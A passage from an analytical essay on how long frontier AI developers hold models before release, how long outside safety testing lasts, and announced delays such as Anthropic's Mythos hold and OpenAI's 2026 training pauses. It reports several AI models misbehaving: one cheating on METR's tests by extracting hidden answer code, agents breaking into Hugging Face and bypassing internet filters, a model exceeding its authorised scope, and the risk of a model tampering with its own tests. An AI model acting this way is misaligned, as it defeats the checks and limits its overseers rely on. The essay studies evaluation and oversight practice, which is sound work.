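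In both accounts, Anthropic waited for rivals to catch up. It wrote in 2023 that it was deploying Claude now that the model was less far ahead of publicly available models, and Amodei said the company felt free to release it once somebody else had started the race. A developer that follows this rule will deliberately spend most or all of its release lead. But Anthropic launched Claude more than three months after ChatGPT came out. If it spent those months on product work it would also have needed in 2022, they count toward b, and the safety delay was roughly six to nine months. The Claude that customers got in 2023 may also have been a better model than the one Anthropic trained in 2022, in which case the gap is between the training of one model and the release of another.

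### Models of 2025 and 2026

Delaney and colleagues write that the exact length of internal use is often unknown for recent models. The table gives the dates for four of these models. An empty cell means there is no firm date.

| Model | End of training | Earliest dated use or test | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | | mid-July 2025 (inferred) | August 2025 (stated) | at least 3 weeks |
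| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | February 2026 (stated) | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | 24 February 2026 (stated) | 7 April 2026, to selected partners (stated) | at least 6 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | | | April 2026 (stated) | |

The GPT-5 date is inferred from OpenAI's statement that METR had access to the model for three weeks before the release. OpenAI may have been using and testing it for much longer. Delaney and colleagues cite the three weeks as an example of how internal-only periods have shortened since GPT-4, but acknowledge in a note that OpenAI's internal testing may have lasted longer. They compare a minimum for GPT-5 with nearly the whole gap for GPT-4, which can't show that gaps have shrunk.

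*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, since updated), a legal analysis, concludes that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally before release. If so, there was some gap between training and release for each model, but the analysis does not give its length.

Mythos Preview is the only model in the table with two stated dates. In April, Anthropic had no plan to make the Preview itself generally available, so extending its gap to the general release in June may combine the February date of one model with the release date of another.

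### Ordinary reasons for a long gap

Post-training, product work and server setup can overlap, so b depends on the slowest sequence of these jobs rather than their total time. If post-training takes 40 days, product work 30 and server setup 90, and all three start together, b is 90 days.

Serving capacity matters most for the largest models, which need many chips to answer each customer. A developer short of chips may wait for more or never sell the model. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one interviewed researcher expected labs to keep their largest models to themselves and use them to train cheaper ones for sale, because selling the largest models would be uneconomical and would let rivals train on the models' answers. An outsider would then measure the gap between training and release for the cheaper model and miss the larger one.

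A developer also has little reason to hurry if a new model barely improves on its current product, and it may go back to training. To outsiders, the extra months can look just like caution, especially if the developer runs safety tests in the meantime and mentions only those.

Some of these causes leave evidence. Tight usage limits or a very high price at launch suggest a shortage of chips, and a model that only just beats its predecessor may have been held back while the lab tried to improve it. A new safeguard that took months to build suggests that safety work caused some of the delay. These signs can't show how many days each cause added, but they can make one explanation of a gap more plausible than another.

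### Using the model before releasing it

Before a model's release, the developer's staff may use it to build the next one. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that this gives developers a reason to withhold their best models. AI researchers' work is scarce and valuable, so a company that automates it can extend its lead and then automate more. Delaney and colleagues add that a company may not want to sell rivals a model that would speed up their research too.

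Suppose that a new model makes research 25% faster, and its developer delays the release by 60 days while its own staff use it. In that time the developer makes 75 days' worth of progress at the old pace, and its rival makes 60. Both would have made 75 if the developer had released the model immediately and the rival's researchers had been able to use it just as well. The developer loses 60 days of sales but extends its internal lead by 15 days' worth of work at the old pace. It may gain more if it uses the chips that would have served customers for research.

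A long gap between training and release can mean less caution. A developer that delays release avoids the risks of public misuse but may reach a more dangerous model sooner, and outsiders have less chance to notice problems with the current one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of public deployment, because choices that no outsider can examine shape later systems. In interviews, 20 researchers gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release.

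How a lab uses a model before release matters more here than how long it waits. Anthropic said it used the first Claude for safety research while holding it back, which is very different from spending a year training a successor. Release doesn't end the risk from internal use, since a company may give a model more autonomy and access inside its own systems even after releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) separates "unreleased" models from internally deployed ones for this reason.

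### Past gaps as a baseline

A developer's earlier releases can provide a rough value for b. Suppose that the invented developer from the first section, whose latest model took 120 days to reach the public, had needed 50, 60 and 90 days for its three previous models and had announced no delay to any of them. If b was in that range, the safety delay was between 30 and 70 days. Since the rival matched the model on day 181, the developer would have spent between 33% and 53% of its lead. Without the earlier gaps, the possible range would be 0% to 66%.

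The method assumes that the earlier gaps contained no safety delay. If the developer holds every model for a month of extra safety testing, that month is part of the baseline and is subtracted, so the result measures only how much longer than usual the developer waited. A developer that has just cut its routine testing could appear to have a negative delay.

Preparation time also varies by model. A small update can run on existing servers inside an existing product, while a much larger model may need new ones. Many releases are now updates, which lowers the average gap between training and release and makes a lab look more cautious than it was when it waits longer to release a large model.

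Frequent releases also make it unclear when each gap begins. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's three autumn releases (Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2) all came from one pretraining run that ended on 1 July 2026. The gaps from that date would be 62, 83 and 131 days, rising only because the pretrained model was getting older. The gap between each model's last checkpoint and its release might be two weeks.

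A developer with a regular schedule can also delay a model without missing a release date. If testers find a dangerous fault in its newest checkpoint, it can release an older one on time and put the repaired one into the next version six weeks later. Outsiders would see two punctual releases, although customers had waited six weeks for the better model. Comparing only major new models avoids some of these problems, but a developer may release those a year or more apart, and by then its staff, tools and chip supply will have changed enough to change b.

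## How long safety testing lasts

Part of the time between training and release goes to safety testing, and developers sometimes publish how long outside testers had. A developer that holds back a finished model until a test is over spends some of its lead, but the length of the test may not be a reliable sign of how cautious the developer was.

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026) collects published figures on how long safety testing lasted. Chen drafted the list with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked it and made some corrections. He advises anyone who needs verified information to consult the original sources. His figures for GPT-4.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 match the developers' system cards, but the GPT-5 dates below rely on his account. The list includes only tests with a published length or date, so it may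 not be typical of the industry.

### Four kinds of testing time

"Two weeks of testing" can refer to at least four different quantities, and whether a test seems ample or rushed can depend on which one is used.

One measure of how long safety testing lasts is the calendar time a tester has access to the model. According to Chen, METR received a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August. OpenAI's statement about three weeks of access would suggest a start one week later.

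Testers usually work on a model for less time than they have access to it. METR's work on GPT-5 took three of those four weeks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, spent three working days on Opus 4.6. Chen warns that a tester who gets a model seven days before launch may have less than seven days to test it.

Testing can influence a release only if the results arrive before the developer decides to go ahead. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the launch. OpenAI's outside testers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but OpenAI released the model on 13 May, so about six weeks of testing came too late to delay the release. The date of the decision is rarely public, but it can be no later than the release date.

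The UK institute began testing Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025 and continued for eight days, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). It finished four days before the release on 24 November if those were calendar days, but on the day of the release if they were working days.

The last thing to measure is how long testers spent on the version that customers get. METR had GPT-4.5 for seven days, but OpenAI (2025) notes that this was an earlier checkpoint, so METR may have spent no time on the released model. The UK institute also tested an early version of Opus 4.5. Anthropic found that the released version refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the early one and mentioned being tested somewhat more often, but saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage. Testing an early checkpoint can therefore be informative, though outsiders have to trust the developer's comparison.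 They had slightly more evidence for Opus 4.6, because the institute later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

OpenAI and METR gave different lengths for METR's work on o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, and the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI wrote that the work "spanned 15 days", while METR called it three weeks. Both may be right, because 15 working days are three weeks.

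### Against a standard of 20 business days

Chen quotes two documents from 2025 that suggest how long testing should take. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says testers often need at least 20 business days to carry out the stages of evaluating a substantially novel system.

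The table converts the lengths of five of the tests to weekdays, ignoring public holidays. A dash means neither Chen nor the system card gives a figure.

| Model and tester | First access before release | Testing work | Weekdays of work | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, METR | 7 days | up to 7 days | up to 5 | earlier checkpoint |
| o3, METR | – | 15 days or three weeks | 10 to 15 | earlier checkpoints |
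| GPT-5, METR | 28 days | three weeks | 15 to 17 | pre-release checkpoints |
| Claude Opus 4.5, UK institute | at least 11 days | 8 days | 6 to 8 | early checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.6, UK institute | – | 3 working days | 3 | early checkpoint |

None of the five reaches 20 days of work, though GPT-5's access window, from 10 July to the day before the release, was exactly 20 weekdays long. Whether that window meets the standards depends on how one reads them. AEF-1 refers to the time needed to carry out an evaluation, which seems to mean working time. The EU wording, "a period of at least 20 business days", might cover a window in which testers had the model but did not use it throughout.

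The comparison is a bit unfair in some of these cases. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and o3 before the EU published its code, and both documents allow exceptions. Anthropic could argue that Opus 4.6, released 73 days after Opus 4.5, was an update and not a substantially novel system. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 4.6 saturated all of the company's cybersecurity tests and showed skills that earlier models lacked. That seems like a reason to give testers more time than they had with Opus 4.5, but the UK institute reported having less.

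The comparison is hard to extend to models released since June 2026. METR's (2026) report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI provided but not how long METR had it. METR had unusually deep access: the final checkpoint, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought (the text it writes while working out an answer). Anthropic reports that the UK institute tested Claude Opus 5, released in July, on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Both cases show that outside testing continued, but neither provides a number of days for the table.

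### Have tests become shorter?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The report drew on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week and that one current tester called the change "reckless". The Financial Times also reported that GPT-4's testers had found some of its dangers only after two months. If so, none of the five tests in the table would have lasted long enough to find them, at least with the methods of 2022.

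The complaints were about thoroughness as well as time. OpenAI had promised to check whether people could misuse its models, for example to develop biological weapons. Such checks can involve training a model further on specialised data. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of the models it released.

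OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said that nobody had set a standard for how much additional training such tests require, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

The most striking comparison in this coverage, six months for GPT-4 against days for o3, uses figures that measure different periods. Six months is roughly the whole time between GPT-4's training and its release, and Chen found no published figure for how long any outside tester had the model. The days for o3 are how long individual testers had, and METR's own work on o3 lasted at least 15 days. The sources' experience is better evidence, because people who have tested several models can compare their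 own deadlines. The sources told the newspaper that they would normally have had several months.

The dated entries don't show a steady decline. To look for one, it makes sense to follow the same tester with the same developer:

- METR had o1-preview for six days in September 2024 and GPT-4.5 for seven days in February 2025. Its work on o3 that April took 15 days or three weeks, its work on GPT-5 in the summer took three weeks, and its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November took about two.
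- The UK institute had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week in September 2025. It then spent eight days on Opus 4.5 in November and three working days on Opus 4.6 early in 2026.

Both series rise and then fall. METR's time with OpenAI's models was growing around the time the Financial Times reported the cuts. The latest dated test in Chen's list, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, lasted eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026, and covered two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. METR had about as long with GPT-4.5 more than a year earlier.

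Starting with GPT-4o gives a steeper decline but repeats the mistake of the GPT-4 comparison. GPT-4o's outside testers were at work for about two and a half months before the launch, a figure Chen inferred from the dates of the whole testing programme. Different people may have had the model at different times during the programme, so the figure can't be compared with one organisation's eight days.

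In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. This fits the latest figures for METR and the UK institute, but the article doesn't give the dates or model names needed to add its cases to the series. The fairest reading is probably that outside tests have been short since at least 2024, some grew longer in 2025, and some have since become shorter again.

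Axios also reports that testers often have to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on their usage. A count of days doesn't capture these limits. If four organisations split a fixed allowance equally over eight days, each gets as much use of the model as it would in two days with the whole allowance to itself. Caps can matter a great deal for long tasks. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR set 170 tasks and allowed up to 32 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) for each attempt, so one attempt at every task could use up to 5.4 billion tokens.

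Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that outside testers get short windows and limited access because developers let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. A tester in that position can't easily insist on another two weeks and may be reluctant to complain publicly about not getting it, which would make the problem look smaller than it is.

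### What a test costs in lead time

A test costs lead only if the release has to wait for it.

Say that a test starts s days after the end of training and takes w days, and that engineers then need f days to fix what it finds. If the release waits for the fixes, and b is again the ordinary preparation time, the test adds

max(0, s + w + f − b)

days to the wait. In other words, only the part that runs past the ordinary preparation time counts.

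The hypothetical developer from the first section has 60 days of ordinary preparation and a lead of 121 days. If a test of 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, starts on day 20, it is over by day 48 and uses none of the lead unless it finds a problem. A one-week test that starts on day 58 ends on day 65, so it uses five days of the lead even though it is shorter. If the four-week test finds a fault that takes 30 days to fix, the model is ready on day 78, and the developer has spent 18 days, or 15% of its lead.

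Developers have good reason to avoid a long test that starts only when everything else is ready. If the developer of a model that spent the median seven weeks at the top of Epoch's index had first held it back for 28 days of testing, and the rival had still caught up on the same date, testing would have taken 28 days of a 77-day lead, or 36%. A week of testing would have taken 7 days of a 56-day lead, or 12.5%.

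Labs do much of their safety testing before a model is finished. Anthropic evaluated checkpoints of Opus 4.5 throughout its training. Trials with human participants and attacks by outside experts took longer, so the company ran them on an earlier checkpoint and used automated tests to argue that the released model was equally capable. OpenAI also ran automated tests during GPT-4.5's training, then again on the launched model. This is a sensible way to fit in slow tests, but it means weeks of serious safety work may not delay the release at all.

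A short test can also be as good as a longer one if more of it is automated. For its audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an AI model conduct about 2,400 simulated investigations. In a separate exercise, it ran 20 auditing agents at a time, pooled their findings, had a model suggest 20 new lines of inquiry, and repeated this about 50 times. No human team could do that in a week. This supports OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times, but only for tests that can be automated.

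Automating safety tests has its own risk. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for testing Opus 4.6, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". If the model had been trying to deceive them, it could have tampered with its own tests. Anthropic didn't think this was a significant danger with Opus 4.6, but warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The rush is also modest evidence about how Anthropic used its lead, because a company that fixes its tests under time pressure is probably not delaying the release for as long as the tests need.

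Earlier work can shorten a test too. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 also considered what OpenAI might build next by improving similar models. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max arrived three months later, METR mainly had to check whether it fitted the expected trend, and concluded that it did. Two weeks may have been enough for that, although METR did not manage a fully fair comparison between its own software for running the model and OpenAI's. The UK institute's drop from eight days to three may also partly reflect earlier work, because it had already built realistic simulations to test whether Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research, and it studied the same behaviour in Opus 4.6.

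More time would clearly have improved some tests. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the abilities of o1-preview and o1-mini in the days it had with them. Small changes to the software around the models had raised their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR also tested o3 "in a relatively short time" with simple software and expected that more effort would produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. These short tests may have underestimated the models' abilities, which is a worse error in a safety test than overestimating them.

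Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. In preliminary tests it found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often said that it was being tested, and a model that knows this may behave well for that reason alone. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. In a summary that Anthropic published in the system card, Apollo asks readers not to count the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match its developer's intentions.

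Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first got it, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that for testing. This case is more informative than most entries in Chen's list because we know which experiments Apollo would have run with more time. Anthropic did not delay the release for them, so it spent none of its lead on them. The decision wasn't necessarily careless, since Anthropic had its own extensive tests and nobody knew whether Apollo's experiments would work.

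The UK institute tested the same model, Opus 4.6, in three working days and reached clearer findings than Apollo. It found no sabotage in its tasks, but the model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, though it could often recognise a test when asked, so the institute cautioned that it might behave differently in real use. Apollo's test took longer and was inconclusive, yet it would look more thorough if judged by calendar time alone.

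More time would not have solved every problem either. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. Another month with the same tasks might have narrowed that range, but it would not have settled how to treat the cheating, so a developer that waited could have lost a meaningful part of its lead and learned little. METR instead relied on the general trend and on scores that OpenAI shared, and judged that the model was not far beyond others in software and research.

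### Harm before release

All of these figures rest on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous when it is released. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks this is out of date. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted. He argues that a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or the developer's own tests, so outside testers who start just before the launch are too late.

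He had a recent example from the week before the Axios report, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. A longer wait before release would not have prevented that. METR had also argued, in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that a model that speeds up AI research, or copies itself and evades control, can cause harm before the public has access to it. METR therefore tried to forecast the next six months of development as well as judging one model. It has also argued, in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, that tests of a fully trained model can offer only limited assurance.

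Hobbhahn's argument is convincing for harm that a model causes by itself, but less so for misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon usually can't get it from a model that only the developer's staff can use. Release is therefore still the important step for misuse, and a test that ends a week before release can still be early enough to prevent harm if the developer is willing to change its plans.

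If developers take the argument seriously, the length of testing before release will become an even worse measure of caution. Suppose a developer lets outsiders test a model at three points during training and pauses the run for a week each time. The testers will already know the finished model well, so they will need only three days for a last check. Someone who looked only at those three days would think the testing was hurried, although the developer had already given up three weeks during training.

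## Announced delays and the missing counterfactual

Sometimes a developer announces that it held a model back. Outsiders can then examine the claimed delay, but they still don't know when the model would otherwise have been released. Mythos is the best-documented case.

### The Mythos hold

Amodei made his claim about Mythos in a 21 October X post, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He was answering a critic, and he listed decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. He said it would have been "much more economically rational to simply release the model to everyone" than to limit it to a few partners until June. He also said the wait gave many companies time to secure their systems before such models became widely available. He didn't say how many months the lead was or what the lost sales were worth.

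Anthropic had given the same reason at the time, so Amodei didn't invent the motive in October. In April, Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that Mythos was the first model other than GPT-2 that its developer had at first kept from the public entirely. He believed Anthropic's claim that the danger was real. The company had publicly demonstrated many of the software flaws that Mythos had found, and the biggest technology and security firms were cooperating with it, so he thought a bluff would quickly have backfired. That is a good argument that Mythos was dangerous, but Anthropic may also have had other reasons to keep it off the market.

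The model the public got in June may not have been the one Anthropic had in February. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Ordinary users got Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with strict safeguards, and a small number of partners got Mythos 5, with some of the restrictions lifted. The February model was an early version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said in April it had no plan to release generally. Fable 5 could be the same underlying model with better safeguards, or a newer and better model. Amodei wrote only of "Mythos-class models", which could describe either.

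We can avoid this problem by defining r, the release date, as the day the public could first use a model at least as capable as the one Anthropic was holding back. Then r is 9 June, whichever model Fable 5 is. The date is still slightly unclear for biology, because Anthropic routes requests that trigger Fable 5's biological filter to a weaker model. An August update cut this rerouting by about 85% in the company's own tests.

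Another possible reason for the wait is that Anthropic lacked the chips to sell Mythos to everyone. The evidence for this is circumstantial:

- Mythos is larger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, as Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Mythos #3*, and a larger model generally needs more computing power for every answer.
- Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This shows how much capacity the company wanted, but not whether it was short in April.
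- In late May Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*, an opinion column, described Anthropic as racing to get Mythos "market ready" and Amodei as eager for it to reach the public. That sounds like ordinary preparation, although the work could have been on the safeguards.

Still, a shortage of chips rarely forces a company to sell nothing. Anthropic could have charged a very high price or set tight usage limits, and served as many customers as it had chips for. Amodei's remark about the economically rational choice also implies that a full release was possible, though he wasn't answering a question about chips. I think a fair reading of the evidence should allow for a middle case, in which a shortage made an early release smaller and less profitable but still possible.

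There is also some doubt about how well the hold worked. An unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software engineer.

### What share of the lead Mythos cost

To calculate the share spent, D / L, we need to know when Anthropic could have released Mythos and when a rival matched it. Suppose Anthropic could have released it on 15 March, about three weeks after staff first had it. The safety delay D is then the 86 days from 15 March to 9 June.

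Either GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, or GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, could be OpenAI's first match. If it was Sol, Anthropic's lead without the delay would have been 116 days, and Anthropic spent 74% of that lead. If it was GPT-5.5, the lead would have been 39 days, and Anthropic spent all of it and then waited another 47 days.

A shortage of chips would move the earliest possible release to a later date. The table shows how the answer changes.

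| Earliest possible release | Safety delay D | Share spent if GPT-5.6 Sol is the match | Share spent if GPT-5.5 is the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | 86 days | 74% of 116 days | 221% of 39 days |
| 7 April | 63 days | 68% of 93 days | 394% of 16 days |
| 1 May | 39 days | 57% of 69 days | no lead to spend |
| 1 June | 8 days | 21% of 38 days | no lead to spend |

If Sol is the match, the share isn't very sensitive to the earliest release date until that date gets close to June. Moving that date from mid-March to the start of May, nearly seven weeks, lowers the share from 74% to 57%. Changing the match from Sol to GPT-5.5 has a much larger effect, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's hold ended and released Sol a month after it ended.

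Neither choice is clearly wrong. GPT-5.5 was only three points behind Mythos Preview on Epoch's cybersecurity index, a small gap when scores can be based on just a few tests. Ramez Naam's conversion put Mythos narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models in April, so OpenAI's next release could have matched it in general capability. But if three points is a real difference, GPT-5.5 was still behind in the one field that Anthropic gave as its reason for waiting.

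Amodei's words fit Sol better. A company that gave up a "significant chunk" of its lead presumably had some left when it released the model, so no rival would have caught up by 9 June. Also, 116 days is a several-month lead, while 39 days isn't. But we can infer from this only which match he probably had in mind.

The choice also affects how much good the last weeks of the hold did. If GPT-5.5 was as useful to an attacker as Mythos, from 23 April Anthropic was withholding a capability that people could get from OpenAI, subject to OpenAI's safeguards. In that case, Anthropic was still losing sales by waiting, but it no longer had a lead to give up and was preventing less misuse.

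Constantin reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, nearly equaled Mythos in cyberattack. If we count that as a match and date it to 1 October for convenience, the lead was 200 days and Anthropic spent 43% of it. This seems like the right comparison for estimating how much of the world's time to prepare came from Anthropic's restraint, but not for estimating what the restraint cost Anthropic in the market.

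### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after its agents got past the limits set for them. The first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in of July. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results) for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

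OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September despite the pause. If the pause delayed that release by the full two weeks, Astra would otherwise have come out on 20 August. Measured at an ECI score of 166, which Anthropic reached with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, OpenAI's lead would have been 12 days, and the pause used up more than all of it. Measured at 169, which Anthropic reached with Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the lead would have been 33 days, and the pause used up 42% of it. The actual delay could be shorter, since OpenAI may have continued other launch preparation during the pause.

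We have better evidence of OpenAI's reason for pausing than of Anthropic's reason for holding Mythos. Hugging Face detected the break-in about a week before OpenAI attributed it to its own AI, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, so we don't have to take OpenAI's word that something went wrong. But a company whose models have just attacked another firm has to fix its security to protect its customers and its own computers and to limit its legal risk. OpenAI might have stopped for two weeks even if it had no concern for the wider risks of AI. The time still counts as safety delay because OpenAI spent it reducing risk, but the pause is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without outside scrutiny.

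The September pause was broader. By 25 September OpenAI had said that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a model after training it.) News agencies gave different accounts of the cause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, the pause followed an incident. OpenAI also had no release lead at that point, at least on Epoch's index, because Opus 5.5 had matched Astra three days earlier.

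The end of the second pause is harder to date. OpenAI set no deadline and said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so it had presumably gone back to testing and running its best models with tools by then. If so, that part of the pause lasted at most about 53 days, counting from 25 September. It may have been much shorter, and some training runs may have restarted later than others.

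During this period, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. KTVU dates the decision to 28 September and adds that OpenAI's researchers had voiced safety concerns.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, whereas most announced delays don't come with a planned month. If customers first got an equivalent model with GPT-6.2 on 17 November, they waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned, depending on the intended day in October. If GPT-6.1 was about as capable as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, OpenAI gave up a lead of 9 to 39 days by skipping the October release. But no outsider has scored GPT-6.1, so it might not have been ahead of even Opus 5.5.

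The fault that stopped GPT-6.1 was a commercial problem as well as a safety problem, because few businesses want an agent that does things they haven't authorised. A developer that only wanted to sell a good product would still have had to do some of the repair work, so that part should count as ordinary preparation time. We saw the same difficulty with GPT-4, whose tuning made it both safer and more useful.

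### Anthropic's pretraining delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks". Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights better (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei also said that Anthropic would postpone the run further if needed, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

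Anthropic wasn't clearly ahead when it announced the six-week delay, since Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had come out only eight days apart. Up to June, the median time a model had held first place was seven weeks, so a developer that lost all six weeks could easily fall behind. METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, so each week of delay loses more progress than it used to.

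Amodei wrote that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. If that's right, the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than either of OpenAI's pauses. But four of Anthropic's models had already reached real computer systems outside their test environments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Those incidents together could have led Anthropic to raise its standards, even if no single one prompted the delay.

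Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research and development continued. Anthropic also kept launching products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the essay. It did restrict some models, which is easy to confuse with the pretraining delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of another frontier model while it continued testing. Johnson presents the six weeks as a release delay, but they apply to the start of a training run, and Amodei gave no length for the release pause.

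The difference matters because a late start to training moves t and so doesn't count towards D. The release may also be delayed by less than the six weeks, because Anthropic could run the training on more chips or skip a smaller update it had planned for the spring.

#### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier, on 26 October, in the filing for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the section on risks, it told investors that it had recently postponed pretraining a new base model to guard against theft of the weights. According to Tech Trenches, it gave the length only as "more than a month". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) describes the passage in the same way.

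The two lengths are compatible, since six weeks is more than a month, but neither is precise. A move "from November to January" could be as short as 32 days (30 November to 1 January) or as long as 91 (1 November to 31 January). "At least six weeks" narrows the range to between 42 and 91 days.

The prospectus, as reported, gives theft as the reason for the delay, whereas Amodei's essay adds alignment. Perhaps Anthropic decided between October and November to use the extra time for alignment as well, or perhaps its lawyers included only the reason that affected investors' property. It would be useful to know which, because any company with a valuable secret would want to protect it from thieves. The more of the delay Anthropic needed just to protect the weights, the less of it counts as a sacrifice for safety.

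The timing is also unclear. In October, Hindustan Times described the delay as a pause that Anthropic had made before continuing to train. But if the run was due to begin in November, it wasn't yet late when Anthropic filed the prospectus, and there was no training to continue. The simplest explanation is that the prospectus and the essay describe one decision about a future date, which the newspaper misread. If there were two separate delays, the total is longer than the essay suggests.

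The claim is more credible because it appears in a prospectus, where, as Tech Trenches points out, a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic probably did delay something. Anthropic also had reasons not to boast about its caution to prospective shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety throughout the filing. He also inferred from the filing that Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. A unilateral delay doesn't fit that position, which suggests that Anthropic didn't include it to advertise its caution.

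None of this confirms the original date. Tech Trenches makes the strongest objection to the whole announcement. It argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The first claim may be too strong, because METR researchers who were inside the company from 12 August to 29 October could have seen a schedule. But unless somebody publishes one, the public has only Anthropic's account.

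#### Whether the delay slowed anything down

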